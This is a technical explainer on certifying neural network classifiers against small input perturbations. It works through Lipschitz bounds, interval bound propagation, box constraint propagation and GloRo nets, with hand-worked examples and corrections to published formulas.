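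The ReLU and the second matrix each contribute a factor of √2 to the error. Before the ReLU, a change in x moves both neurons by the same amount in opposite directions. Only the first neuron is active, so the ReLU removes the second neuron's change and shortens the overall change by a factor of √2. The remaining change lies along (1, 0), and the second matrix preserves its length. The matrix would lengthen a change by a factor of √2 only if it lay along (1, 1), which never happens near x = 3.

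Huster, Chiang and Chadha introduced this example in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018). They used the ℓ∞ norm, where the two matrices have norms 1 and 2 and the product is again 2. They also proved that no choice of weights or number of layers brings the product below 2. Their proof adds the total change in a function's slope along a line to the size of the slope at each end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the sum is 4. For a ReLU network whose ℓ∞ norms multiply to k, this sum is at most 2k, so k must be at least 2 to represent |x|. The sine function also has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope never stops oscillating, so no finite k is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well along the whole line.

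Huster and colleagues extend this limit to the Euclidean norm by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, but the column (1, −1) has spectral norm √2 and ℓ∞ norm 1. A direct argument gives the same limit for networks with one hidden layer. Let wᵢ be the weight into neuron i and vᵢ the weight out of it. Far to the right, only neurons with positive wᵢ are active, so their products vᵢwᵢ must add up to the slope 1. Far to the left, the products for negative wᵢ must add up to −1. So the absolute values |vᵢwᵢ| sum to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖v‖ ‖w‖ is also at least 2.

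The ball rule uses only the fact that ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1. The absolute value function has the same constant. If it replaced ReLU in this network, the output would be |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the bound of 2 would be exact. A method that uses only the activation function's Lipschitz constant therefore can't give a bound below 2 for the ReLU network either.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, use a stronger property. ReLU is the average of the identity and the absolute value, ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, and for two weight matrices this leads to the bound

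(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)/2.

For the |x| network, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is the true constant. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), W₂W₁ = 2, so the bound remains at (2 + 2)/2 = 2, although its true constant is also 1.

Combettes and Pesquet also drew 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs and layers of 10, 6 and 3 neurons. The corresponding bound for three weight matrices averaged 67% of the product of the spectral norms. A sharper bound, which takes the worst combination of active and inactive neurons, averaged 45%, so more than half of the product was avoidable on average in these small networks.

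### Typical and worst-case perturbations

When a perturbation is too small to switch any neuron on or off, the ReLU keeps the changes in the active neurons and sets the others to zero. If δ is the change in the pre-activations, its squared length after the ReLU is the sum of δᵢ² over the active neurons. If half the neurons are active and δ is spread evenly over all the neurons, this sum is half of ‖δ‖², so the perturbation becomes shorter by a factor of √2. Ten such layers shorten it by a factor of 32. The ball bound cannot account for any of this shrinkage, because δ might lie entirely in the active neurons, where the ReLU preserves its full length.

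He initialisation, a common way of choosing a network's starting weights, compensates for the typical loss. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) analyses a variant in which the weights into a layer of N neurons are random, with mean zero and variance 2/N. On average, multiplying by such a matrix doubles a vector's squared length, and the ReLU halves it again. The same happens to a small perturbation, so its squared length stays the same on average from layer to layer.

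The ball grows much faster because a large square matrix with these random entries has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.83. A typical direction grows by √2 in the linear layer and shrinks by √2 at the ReLU, so the ball rule overestimates by a factor of 2 in the linear layer and √2 at the ReLU. Over ten layers, the radius grows by a factor of about 33,000, while a typical perturbation keeps its length.

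An attacker can choose an atypical direction, so a certificate can't rely on the average. The true Lipschitz constant is a fairer comparison. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows how it grows in very wide random networks with one output and no biases. With d inputs and L hidden layers, the Euclidean constant is, with high probability, √(d ln(eL)) up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten increases this expression by a factor of only 1.8, while the nine additional weight matrices multiply the ball bound by about 11,600.

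The theorem requires a width of at least some constant times dL⁶ ln(eL). For ten hidden layers, that is more than three million neurons per input value, times the constant. No practical network is nearly that wide. With random biases, Dirksen and colleagues' upper bound grows roughly with the square root of the depth. An earlier bound by Geuchen and colleagues holds for much narrower networks, but it contains the factor (2√2)ᴸ and so grows as fast as the ball bound.

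### The loss in trained networks

Training changes the weights, so results on random networks may not hold for trained ones. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest point and compare the slope there with the product of the spectral norms.

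| Weight layers | Product of spectral norms | Steepest slope on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

If the excess is spread evenly over the ReLU layers, each layer accounts for a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. Deeper networks were only slightly steeper, and most of the growth was in the bound.

Scaman and Virmaux trace the excess to misalignment between consecutive linear layers. Let u be the output direction of the vector that one linear layer stretches most, and v the direction that the next linear layer stretches most. The product of the spectral norms is exact only if the ReLU turns u into v, but a ReLU can only keep or delete entries. The sum of uᵢvᵢ over the kept neurons is largest in absolute value when the ReLU keeps either all the positive terms or all the negative ones. In the network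 for |x|, uᵢvᵢ is 1/2 for one neuron and −1/2 for the other, so the largest sum is 1/2, which accounts for the missing factor of two.

For two independent random directions in a wide layer, the best sum approaches 1/π. If each matrix stretched one direction far more than all the others, the bound would therefore lose a factor of about 3.14 at every ReLU layer. The loss was smaller in the trained networks, probably because their matrices also stretched other directions considerably.

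The gap is far larger in full-size image classifiers. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The product of the layer bounds was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they found on 200,000 images.

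Part of such a gap could come from steep points that the sample missed. Khromov and Singh checked this in a small network with two inputs by sampling a million points. The steepest slope they found was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389. For the smaller classifier, ResNet-18, they mixed together the images that had the steepest slopes and computed the slopes at a million of these mixtures. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. Sampling cannot rule out a much steeper point elsewhere, but steep points close to the images would have to be very rare to account for a gap of this size.

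## From layer radii to a certificate

Let L(i) be the Lipschitz constant of layer i, counting linear layers and activation functions separately. By the product rule for chains of functions, the ball's radius after k layers is

ρ(k) = ε · L(1) · L(2) · … · L(k).

In a plain ReLU network, only the spectral norms change the radius. Suppose ε = 0.1 and three weight matrices have spectral norms 2, 1.5 and 3. The radius is 0.2 after the first matrix and its ReLU, 0.3 after the second, and 0.9 in the logits.

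Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 calculation is still used. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies it to networks that encode data for transmission.

### Convolutions and branches

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so its factor is again a spectral norm, but the matrix is very large. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and 32 output channels of the same size, it has 131,072 rows and 12,288 columns. Programs therefore estimate the norm by applying the convolution repeatedly, without writing out the matrix.

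*Lipschitz-Margin Training* also gives a cruder bound that needs only the kernel. If W′ is the kernel reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel, the layer's spectral norm lies between ‖W′‖ and √n ‖W′‖, where n is the largest number of kernel positions that cover the same input value. A 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time has n = 9, so the upper bound may be up to three times too large.

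After training, a convolution and the batch normalisation that follows it can be treated as one layer with a single norm. Average pooling over non-overlapping windows of four pixels halves the ball's radius, because a change of length d in a window's pixels moves their mean by at most d/2.

Many image classifiers also contain residual blocks, which compute z + φ(z), where z is the block's input and φ is a few layers. If one branch stays within ρ₁ of its centre and the other within ρ₂, their sum stays within ρ₁ + ρ₂ of the sum of the centres, by the triangle inequality. A residual block therefore multiplies the radius by 1 + Lip(φ), where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ. Lee and colleagues add radii in this way to extend their method to residual networks.

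The factor 1 + Lip(φ) is never less than 1, even if φ cancels part of the input. For φ(z) = −z/2, the block outputs z/2 and halves every distance, but the rule multiplies the radius by 1.5. Over ten blocks with Lip(φ) = 1, the rule multiplies the radius by 1,024.

If a network concatenates the outputs of two branches with radii ρ₁ and ρ₂ instead of adding them, the squared lengths of their changes add, so the new radius is √(ρ₁² + ρ₂²). For example, branches with radii 3 and 4 give a radius of 5 when concatenated and 7 when added.

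Luo and colleagues generalise the addition rule to any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add up the products. They also describe a variant that multiplies the bounds of successive blocks, and they call it significantly tighter, but the two results are equal. For two residual blocks whose branches have constants a and b,

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab,

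with one term for each of the four paths. The product is quicker to compute, because ten blocks have 1,024 paths but only ten factors.

### Comparing the radius with the margin

Let L be the product of all the layer constants, so that the ball in logit space has radius Lε. Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and v = f(x′) − f(x) the change in the logits when x′ replaces x. The gap between logits y and j changes by v_y − v_j. This is the dot product of v with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The length of that vector is √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

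f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) ≥ f_y(x) − f_j(x) − √2 Lε.

The smallest gap at x is the margin. If

margin > √2 Lε,

every gap stays positive and class y wins everywhere in the perturbation ball. Solving for ε gives a certified radius of margin/(√2 L). The inequality has to be strict, because at equality a perturbation of length ε might produce a tie.

The factor √2 arises because the two logits share one radius, r = Lε. If the winning logit falls by the full r, the rival cannot move, and the gap shrinks by r. The gap shrinks most when the winner falls by r/√2 and the rival rises by r/√2, for a total of √2 r, or about 1.41r. If each logit had its own interval of half-width r, the gap could shrink by 2r.

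Brau and colleagues state the test for any ℓp norm. The factor becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and L must be the Lipschitz constant for that norm. The factor is √2 for p = 2. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1 and the factor is 2, because the logits move independently. For the ℓ1 norm, the factor is 1, because the absolute changes of all the logits add up to at most r.

Luo and colleagues also obtain a factor of √2, but their derivation has a gap. They pair the correct logit with the largest other logit and use the side-by-side rule to give the pair a constant of √2 L. Subtracting one logit from the other can multiply this constant by another √2, so their argument proves only 2L. The pair's constant is in fact L, because the largest of several logits never changes by more than the one that changes most. The subtraction then gives √2 L.

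### Stopping the ball one layer early

The √2 test first encloses the logits in a ball and then asks how far two of them can approach each other. But the last layer is linear, so we can find the worst gap directly from the ball before it. Let h be the centre of that ball, ρ(K−1) its radius, and W_y and W_j the rows of the last weight matrix W that produce logits y and j. Moving from h to h′ changes the gap by

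(W_y − W_j) · (h′ − h),

which is at least −‖W_y − W_j‖ ρ(K−1). The prediction is therefore stable if

f_y(x) − f_j(x) > ‖W_y − W_j‖ ρ(K−1) for every class j other than y.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* introduced both tests and used this sharper one in its experiments. Lee and colleagues call the underlying set an ellipsoidal outer bound, because W maps the last hidden ball to an ellipsoid. The √2 test uses a ball that contains this ellipsoid, so it also allows for logit changes that W cannot produce from the last hidden ball.

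The row-difference test never certifies less than the √2 test. The vector W_y − W_j is the transpose of W applied to the vector of length √2 from the previous derivation, so its length is at most √2 ‖W‖. It can be much shorter, because adding the same vector to every row of W can increase the spectral norm of W without limit while leaving the row differences unchanged. This addition shifts all the logits equally, so the gaps between them also stay the same.

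The test has to cover every other class, not just the runner-up. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and 3, ρ(K−1) is 0.8, and the differences between the first class's row and the other two rows have lengths 1 and 3. The runner-up trails by 1 and can gain at most 0.8 on the first class. The third class trails by 2 but can gain up to 2.4, so certification fails.

### A network worked by hand

The example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two classes and no biases. The first weight matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the second has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). The input is x = (1, −1), and ε = 0.5.

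The pre-activations are (2, −1), and the ReLU turns them into (2, 0). The first logit is 1·2 − 2·0 = 2 and the second is 0, so the network predicts the first class with a margin of 2. The first matrix has spectral norm 2, which doubles the radius to 1, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The hidden ball therefore has centre (2, 0) and radius 1.

The √2 test requires the spectral norm of the second matrix, which is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is also the radius in logit space. Multiplying it by √2 gives about 3.41, which is more than the margin, so the test fails.

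For the sharper test we subtract the rows, which gives (1, −3), a vector of length √10. The lower bound on the margin is 2 − √10 ≈ −1.16, so this test fails too.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Value at ε = 0.5 | Certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 test | 2 − 6.83ε | −1.41 | 0.293 |
| Row differences | 2 − 6.32ε | −1.16 | 0.316 |
| Exact calculation | 2 − 2ε | 1 | 1 |

This network is small enough that the exact result is easy to find. If we add a to the first input and b to the second, the second hidden neuron stays at zero as long as b is at most 1. The margin is then 2 + 2a until the first neuron also reaches zero. The margin first reaches zero at a = −1, and the closest such input to x is (0, −1), at a distance of 1.

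The row-difference test fails because the hidden ball contains the point (1.68, 0.95), where the margin would be −1.16. The second neuron would have to output 0.95 to produce this point, but its pre-activation stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so it outputs zero for every perturbed input. A separate interval for this neuron would exclude the point.

### Training on worst-case logits

Ordinary training does not keep the radius small, because its loss depends only on the logits at the unperturbed inputs. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For logits z and correct class y it equals

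CE(z, y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k))),

where the sum runs over all classes k other than y. It approaches zero when the correct logit is far above all the others.

To train for certificates, one can compute the same loss from worst-case logits. Lee and colleagues leave the logit of the correct class y unchanged and raise the logit of every other class k by the most that the gap between the two can shrink within the outer bound. This amount is √2 Lε for every class if the bound is a ball in logit space, and ‖W_y − W_k‖ ρ(K−1) if it is the ellipsoid. With z̄ as the resulting logits, z̄_y − z̄_k is the smallest gap between classes y and k in the outer bound.

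The loss at z̄ is an upper bound on the loss at every perturbed input. Take any logit vector ζ in the outer bound. For each k,

ζ_y − ζ_k ≥ z̄_y − z̄_k, and so exp(−(ζ_y − ζ_k)) ≤ exp(−(z̄_y − z̄_k)).

Adding these inequalities over all k and taking logarithms gives CE(ζ, y) ≤ CE(z̄, y). The outer bound contains all the logits that perturbed inputs can produce, which completes the proof. The vector z̄ may lie outside the outer bound, because the correct class's smallest margin over each rival class may occur at a different point.

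If the first class is correct, the ordinary loss at x in the worked network is 0.13. The largest loss at any perturbed input is 0.31, and the worst-case logits (2, 3.16) give a loss of 1.43.

If the loss at the worst-case logits is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the example is certified, because each exponential in the sum must be less than 1 and every worst-case gap is therefore positive. Any example the method cannot certify as correct and stable thus has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, so the share of such examples in the training set is at most the average worst-case loss divided by ln 2.

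Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 cL to every logit except the correct one, where c is the radius the developer wants to certify. L depends on the weights, so gradient descent can lower the loss by widening the margins or by reducing the spectral norms. Reducing L does not by itself increase the certified radius. For example, dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten also divides L and every margin by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function.

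*Lipschitz-Margin Training* tested its new loss on a classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 with the new loss. The second figure is slightly more than 0.97, the median distance at which an attack fooled the ordinary network. The bound also became tighter. The computed Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the steepest slope the experimenters found in the ordinary network, and 1.42 times the steepest they found after Lipschitz-margin training.

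The gain was smaller for a 16-layer residual network trained on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, while accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%. More than half the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, but the attack failed on more than half even at 0.5, about 17 times larger. A stronger attack might have succeeded on more images, but much of this difference probably arises because the bound is looser in a deeper network.

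Lee and colleagues tested how much of the training loss should come from the worst-case logits. Their method also uses a box, and they trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they gradually changed the weight of the worst-case loss to 1 during training, certified accuracy was 49.7%. When they kept the weight at 0.01, certified accuracy was 20.7%. Accuracy under attack was almost the same in both cases, at 59.9% and 59.6%, so the larger weight had mainly made the network easier to certify.

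### An extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the test into the network's output. A globally-robust network, or GloRo net, has one additional class, written ⊥, which means that the network abstains. Let j be the class with the largest ordinary logit and K_i a Lipschitz bound for logit i alone. The logit of the extra class is

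f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)ε.

Within the perturbation ball, logit j can fall by at most K_jε and logit i can rise by at most K_iε. If f_j(x) is larger than f_⊥(x), no other logit i can exceed logit j anywhere in the ball, so any prediction other than ⊥ is already certified.

In the worked network, the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1) have lengths √5 and 1, and the first layer doubles distances, so K₁ = 4.47 and K₂ = 2. At ε = 0.5 the extra logit is 3.24, which exceeds the top logit of 2, so the network abstains. This version certifies every ε below 0.309. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that replaces K_i + K_j with a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two logits. Computing that bound from the row differences again gives a radius of 0.316.

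No classifier with more than one class can be robust at every input, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. A GloRo net therefore needs to be able to abstain, and it surrounds each boundary with a zone in which it predicts ⊥. Any two inputs that it assigns to different ordinary classes must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie in both perturbation balls and need to belong to both classes.

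Training uses cross-entropy loss with ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct. This changes the loss less than Lipschitz-margin training does. Suppose there are 200 classes, the correct logit leads every rival by 5, and no gap can shrink by more than 3, so the prediction is certified. Lipschitz-margin training raises all 199 rivals by 3, giving a loss of 3.33. A GloRo net leaves the rivals unchanged and adds one logit that trails the correct one by 2, giving a loss of 0.91. Leino and colleagues explain this geometrically, writing that their method avoids penalising boundaries far from x.

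*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* also uses the name "GloRo" for a simpler method, which adds a penalty on the network's Lipschitz bound to the loss. This penalty also shrinks the bound, but it does not compare the bound with each example's margin.

Leino and colleagues used only a global bound, yet they certified more images than Lee and colleagues had with a bound adapted to each input. At a radius of 36/255, their certified accuracy was 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 51.3% and 20.1% for Lee and colleagues' method, box constraint propagation. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds instead of 5.8. Part of the gain in accuracy came from replacing ReLU with pairwise sorting, but Leino and colleagues report that their networks matched or exceeded the earlier results with ReLU too.

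They also prove that using a global constant need not be a disadvantage in principle. If local Lipschitz constants are enough to certify a classifier's predictions on a finite set of points, then there is another function that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant is enough to certify them. The proof constructs a function whose size at each point is the distance to the nearest boundary between differently labelled regions, so that it is equally steep everywhere.

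The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this function or that multiplying layer norms will give its true constant. For example, suppose the points −2 and 2 on a line belong to one class and 0 belongs to the other. The score |x| − 1 has the correct sign and an absolute value of 1 at all three points, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so it certifies every ε below 1. But Huster and colleagues showed that the layer norms of a ReLU network computing |x| multiply to at least 2, so the layer product can certify only ε below 0.5.

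The same kind of loss remained in the trained GloRo nets, though it was much smaller than in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the global bound was 15.8, and the steepest slope that Leino and colleagues could find was 11.0. They estimated that using 11.0 as the bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The higher figure would not be proven, since steeper points may exist, but it indicates how much a tighter global bound could add. The maximum slope near each test image was lower still, averaging 3.7.

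## Combining the ball with a box

Unlike the ball, a box can represent the fact that the second neuron in the worked network does not move. But boxes grow when a layer merely rotates its input. Box constraint propagation (BCP), the method of Lee and colleagues, therefore uses both a ball and a box in the final test.

### Interval arithmetic

A centre m and a half-width rᵢ for each neuron i define a box, in which neuron i lies between mᵢ − rᵢ and mᵢ + rᵢ. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns it into a box with

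centre Wm + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. To see why, suppose input j changes by δⱼ. Output i then changes by Σ Wᵢⱼδⱼ. This sum is largest when every δⱼ has the full size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, which gives Σ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ. For a row with the entries 3 and −4 and half-widths 1 and 0.5, the output can change by 3 + 2 = 5.

ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. The interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, and the interval from −3 to −1 becomes the single point 0. The first interval's centre moves from 1 to 1.5, although ReLU leaves 1 unchanged. The box's centre, unlike the ball's, is therefore not always the network's value at x.

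Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats these two steps up to the logits. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes it as a simple application of interval arithmetic, which dates from the 1950s, and states that computing all the intervals takes as much computation as four evaluations of the network.

In the network for |x| at x = 3 and ε = 0.5, the first pre-activation lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second between −3.5 and −2.5. The ReLU sets the second to zero, so the output lies between 2.5 and 3.5. This is the exact range, while the ball bound gives an interval twice as wide.

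IBP's bounds are usually much looser on networks trained without it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that a suitable loss and training schedule can make a network adapt so that its intervals are tight. The resulting networks had the best verified accuracy of the time on several image datasets. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the leading methods for training networks against ℓ∞ perturbations all used IBP in some form.

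### Why a box alone is poor for Euclidean perturbations

A rotation by 45 degrees maps a disc around the origin to itself. It turns a square with half-width 1 into a diamond whose corners lie √2 from the centre, so the smallest upright box around the diamond has half-width √2. Interval arithmetic gives the same half-width, because the absolute values in each row of the rotation matrix sum to √2. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but computing a new box after each one makes the final box 16 times as wide as the original square.

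The error accumulates because interval arithmetic discards the dependencies between neurons. Mao and colleagues compare IBP with the smallest possible box for a network without activation functions. With two weight matrices, the smallest box has half-widths |W₂W₁| r, while IBP gives |W₂| |W₁| r. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the first product but not in the second.

In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) call this growth the wrapping effect, a term from the numerical study of differential equations. They calculate that a random rotation or reflection of n neurons widens a cube's bounding box by a factor of about √(2n/π). For 512 neurons the factor is about 18. Five such layers widen the IBP box by a factor of about 1.9 million, although the smallest box around the true image is only about 18 times as wide as the original. Rotations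 and reflections do not change a ball's radius.

Training can reduce the wrapping effect. For two weight matrices, the IBP box is exact for every input box only if the terms summed in each entry of W₂W₁ all have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, if no weights are zero, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d by d product free to choose. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100. They found that IBP training brings networks close to this condition and that the restriction lowers ordinary accuracy.

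For Euclidean perturbations, a box around the input also includes points far outside the perturbation ball. With n input values, the corners of the smallest box containing the ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this factor is about 55.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, show that the factor √n can also affect verifiers far more elaborate than IBP. These verifiers bound each ReLU from above and below by straight lines chosen to be valid on a box. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, three of them verified 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.0% of the images against Euclidean perturbations, taking up to 289 seconds per image. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants verified 47.5% in almost no time, so the network's spectral norms must have been small. SDP-CROWN, which derives the lines from the ball, verified 63.5%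 in 73 seconds per image.

A simple fix is to use the ball for the first layer only. If Wᵢ is row i of the first weight matrix, output i of that layer changes by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ε, and IBP can continue from the resulting box. The box doesn't retain the ball's shape, and later layers widen it as before. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) describes this version and reports that it performed worse than a method based on convex relaxation, which had reached 51.09% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

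### One layer of BCP

BCP keeps the ball throughout, so it can compute a new box around the ball's image at every layer. It starts with the ball of radius ε around x and the smallest box that contains it. It then makes four calculations for each linear layer.

1. It multiplies the ball's radius ρ by the layer's spectral norm. The box plays no part in this.
2. It computes a box around the ball's image. The centre is the network's value at x, and the half-width for neuron i is ‖Wᵢ‖ρ, with the old radius ρ.
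3. It computes a second box from the previous one by interval arithmetic, with half-widths |W| r.
4. It intersects the two boxes by keeping, for each neuron, the smaller upper end and the larger lower end.

Both boxes contain every value the layer can take on the perturbation ball, so their intersection does too. The intersection can't be empty, because it contains the layer's value at x.

Which method gives the narrower interval depends on the neuron. Suppose a row has the entries 3 and 4, ρ = 1, and both incoming neurons have half-width 1. Interval arithmetic gives a half-width of 7 and the ball gives 5, so BCP keeps 5. If an earlier ReLU has fixed the second incoming neuron at zero, interval arithmetic gives 3 while the ball still gives 5, so BCP keeps 3. The ball gives the narrower interval whenever all the incoming half-widths equal ρ, but interval arithmetic can do better once ReLUs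 have shortened some of the intervals.

At a ReLU layer, BCP applies ReLU to both ends of each interval. It could also use the weaker rule that a neuron moves by at most ρ, but this never helps directly after a linear layer. The Euclidean norm of a matrix row is at most the matrix's spectral norm, so each interval already lies within ρ of the ball's centre before the ReLU, and the ReLU cannot increase that distance.

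Huang and colleagues criticise the method because it doesn't use the box to tighten the ball. The ball tightens the box at every layer, but its radius still grows by the global spectral norms. If the box shows that half the neurons in a layer are fixed at zero, the next radius is still as large as if all of them could move.

### A misprint in the published formula

Lee and colleagues describe an intersection in their text, but their equation (8) takes the larger of the two upper bounds and the smaller of the two lower bounds, which gives the smallest box containing both boxes. Huang and colleagues restate the method with the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound, which gives the intersection.

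A program that followed the printed formula would not issue false certificates, because a box that is too large is still an outer bound, but the box would not tighten the bound given by the ball. After a ReLU, the rule in Lee and colleagues' supplement draws a box of half-width ρ around the ball's centre. This box already contains the whole ball, and the printed formula would return one at least as large, so it could not exclude any point of the ball. Since the paper reports bounds much tighter than the ball's, the experiments must have used the intersection.

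### Minimising the margin over both sets

Before the last linear layer, BCP has a ball with centre h and radius ρ, and an interval for each neuron. Together, the intervals form a box. Let c = W_y − W_j be the difference between the last layer's rows for the predicted class y and another class j. The smallest gap between the two logits is the minimum of c · p over all points p in both the ball and the box, plus the difference between the logits' biases.

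With the ball alone, the minimum is at p = h − ρc/‖c‖, which gives the row-difference test. BCP starts from this point and corrects it as follows.

1. If every entry of p lies in its interval, stop.
2. Move each entry that lies outside its interval to the nearest end and fix it there.
3. Multiply the displacements pᵢ − hᵢ of the free entries by a common factor η, so that p is again at distance ρ from h. Return to the first step.

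The factor is

η = √(ρ² − Σ (pᵢ − hᵢ)² over the fixed entries) / √(Σ (pᵢ − hᵢ)² over the free entries).

It is never less than 1, because the centre h lies in the box, so moving an entry back to its interval shortens its displacement and leaves more of the radius for the others. A fixed entry never needs to be freed, because the free entries only move further out. Each pass fixes at least one more entry, so a layer of n neurons needs at most n passes. If no free entry can still affect the gap, p is at the worst point of the whole box and the procedure stops.

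In an example with three neurons and ρ = 1, the gap shrinks by 2a + 2b + d when the neurons rise by a, b and d. The box limits these rises to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

| Step | Rises (a, b, d) | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ball alone | (0.667, 0.667, 0.333) | 3.000 |
| After fixing a | (0.400, 0.820, 0.410) | 2.849 |
| After fixing b | (0.400, 0.800, 0.447) | 2.847 |

Fixing the first neuron pushes the second slightly past its limit, so a second pass is needed. The box alone would allow a loss of 0.8 + 1.6 + 1 = 3.4. The ball and box together allow a smaller loss than either alone, because each set's worst point lies outside the other.

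Lee and colleagues prove by contradiction that the final point is optimal. There is also a shorter argument. When the procedure stops with p at distance ρ from h, there is a number t > 0 such that each pᵢ is the point in its interval nearest to hᵢ − tcᵢ. Completing the square shows that p minimises c · q + ‖q − h‖²/(2t) over all q in the box. If q also lies in the ball, then

c · q ≥ c · p + (‖p − h‖² − ‖q − h‖²)/(2t) ≥ c · p,

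because p is at distance ρ from the centre and q is no further away. One of the conference reviewers of Lee and colleagues' paper noted that the whole problem therefore amounts to a search for one number.

The same argument shows that the bound is still valid if the procedure stops early. After any complete pass, p is the exact minimum over the ball and the intervals of the entries fixed so far, and leaving out the other intervals can only make the bound looser. Lee and colleagues used one pass during training on CIFAR-10, where they found it sufficient, and on Tiny ImageNet, where they did not have enough memory for more. They ran the procedure to the end in testing.

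### The worked network with a box

In the worked network at ε = 0.5, the input box runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −1.5 to −0.5. The first matrix doubles the first entry and keeps the second, so the pre-activations lie between 1 and 3 and between −1.5 and −0.5. The matrix's rows have lengths 2 and 1, so the box around the ball's image has these same bounds. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and reduces the second to zero.

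The hidden ball has centre (2, 0) and radius 1, and c = (1, −3). BCP starts at (1.684, 0.949), where the margin would be −1.16. The second entry must be zero, so BCP fixes it at that value. This leaves the full radius of 1 for the first entry, whose displacement changes from −0.316 to −1. The new point, (1, 0), lies in the box and has a margin of 1.

Certification therefore succeeds, and the bound of 1 equals the true minimum. The bound is 2 − 2ε for every ε below 1, so BCP certifies exactly the perturbations to which the prediction is robust. The ball alone certifies the prediction only up to ε = 0.316.

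With the misprinted intersection, the second interval would run from −1 to 1. The starting point would already lie in the box, and the bound would remain at −1.16.

The published algorithm has a second error, which is more serious because it can produce false certificates. It multiplies the free entries by η instead of multiplying their displacements from h. The two are the same if h is zero, as the proof in the supplement assumes. Here η is 3.16, so the published step moves the first entry to 5.32, and the next pass brings it back to 3, the upper end of its interval. The algorithm therefore returns a margin of 3, the largest possible value instead of the smallest. If the first logit had a bias of −1.5, the true margin could fall to −0.5, but the published algorithm would return 1.5 and certify the prediction.

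IBP alone also finds the exact answer in this example, because the first matrix is diagonal. Suppose we add a 45-degree rotation before it and choose x so that the pre-activations are still (2, −1). The rows keep their lengths, so BCP still certifies every ε below 1. The half-widths from interval arithmetic grow by a factor of √2, so IBP certifies only ε below 0.707.

### The experiments of 2020

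To measure how much the box helps, Lee and colleagues computed how far the gaps between logits could shrink, averaged over all pairs of classes. For networks trained with BCP, adding the box reduced this amount by an average of 55.4% on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The box also makes this amount vary from input to input, because different inputs switch off different neurons.

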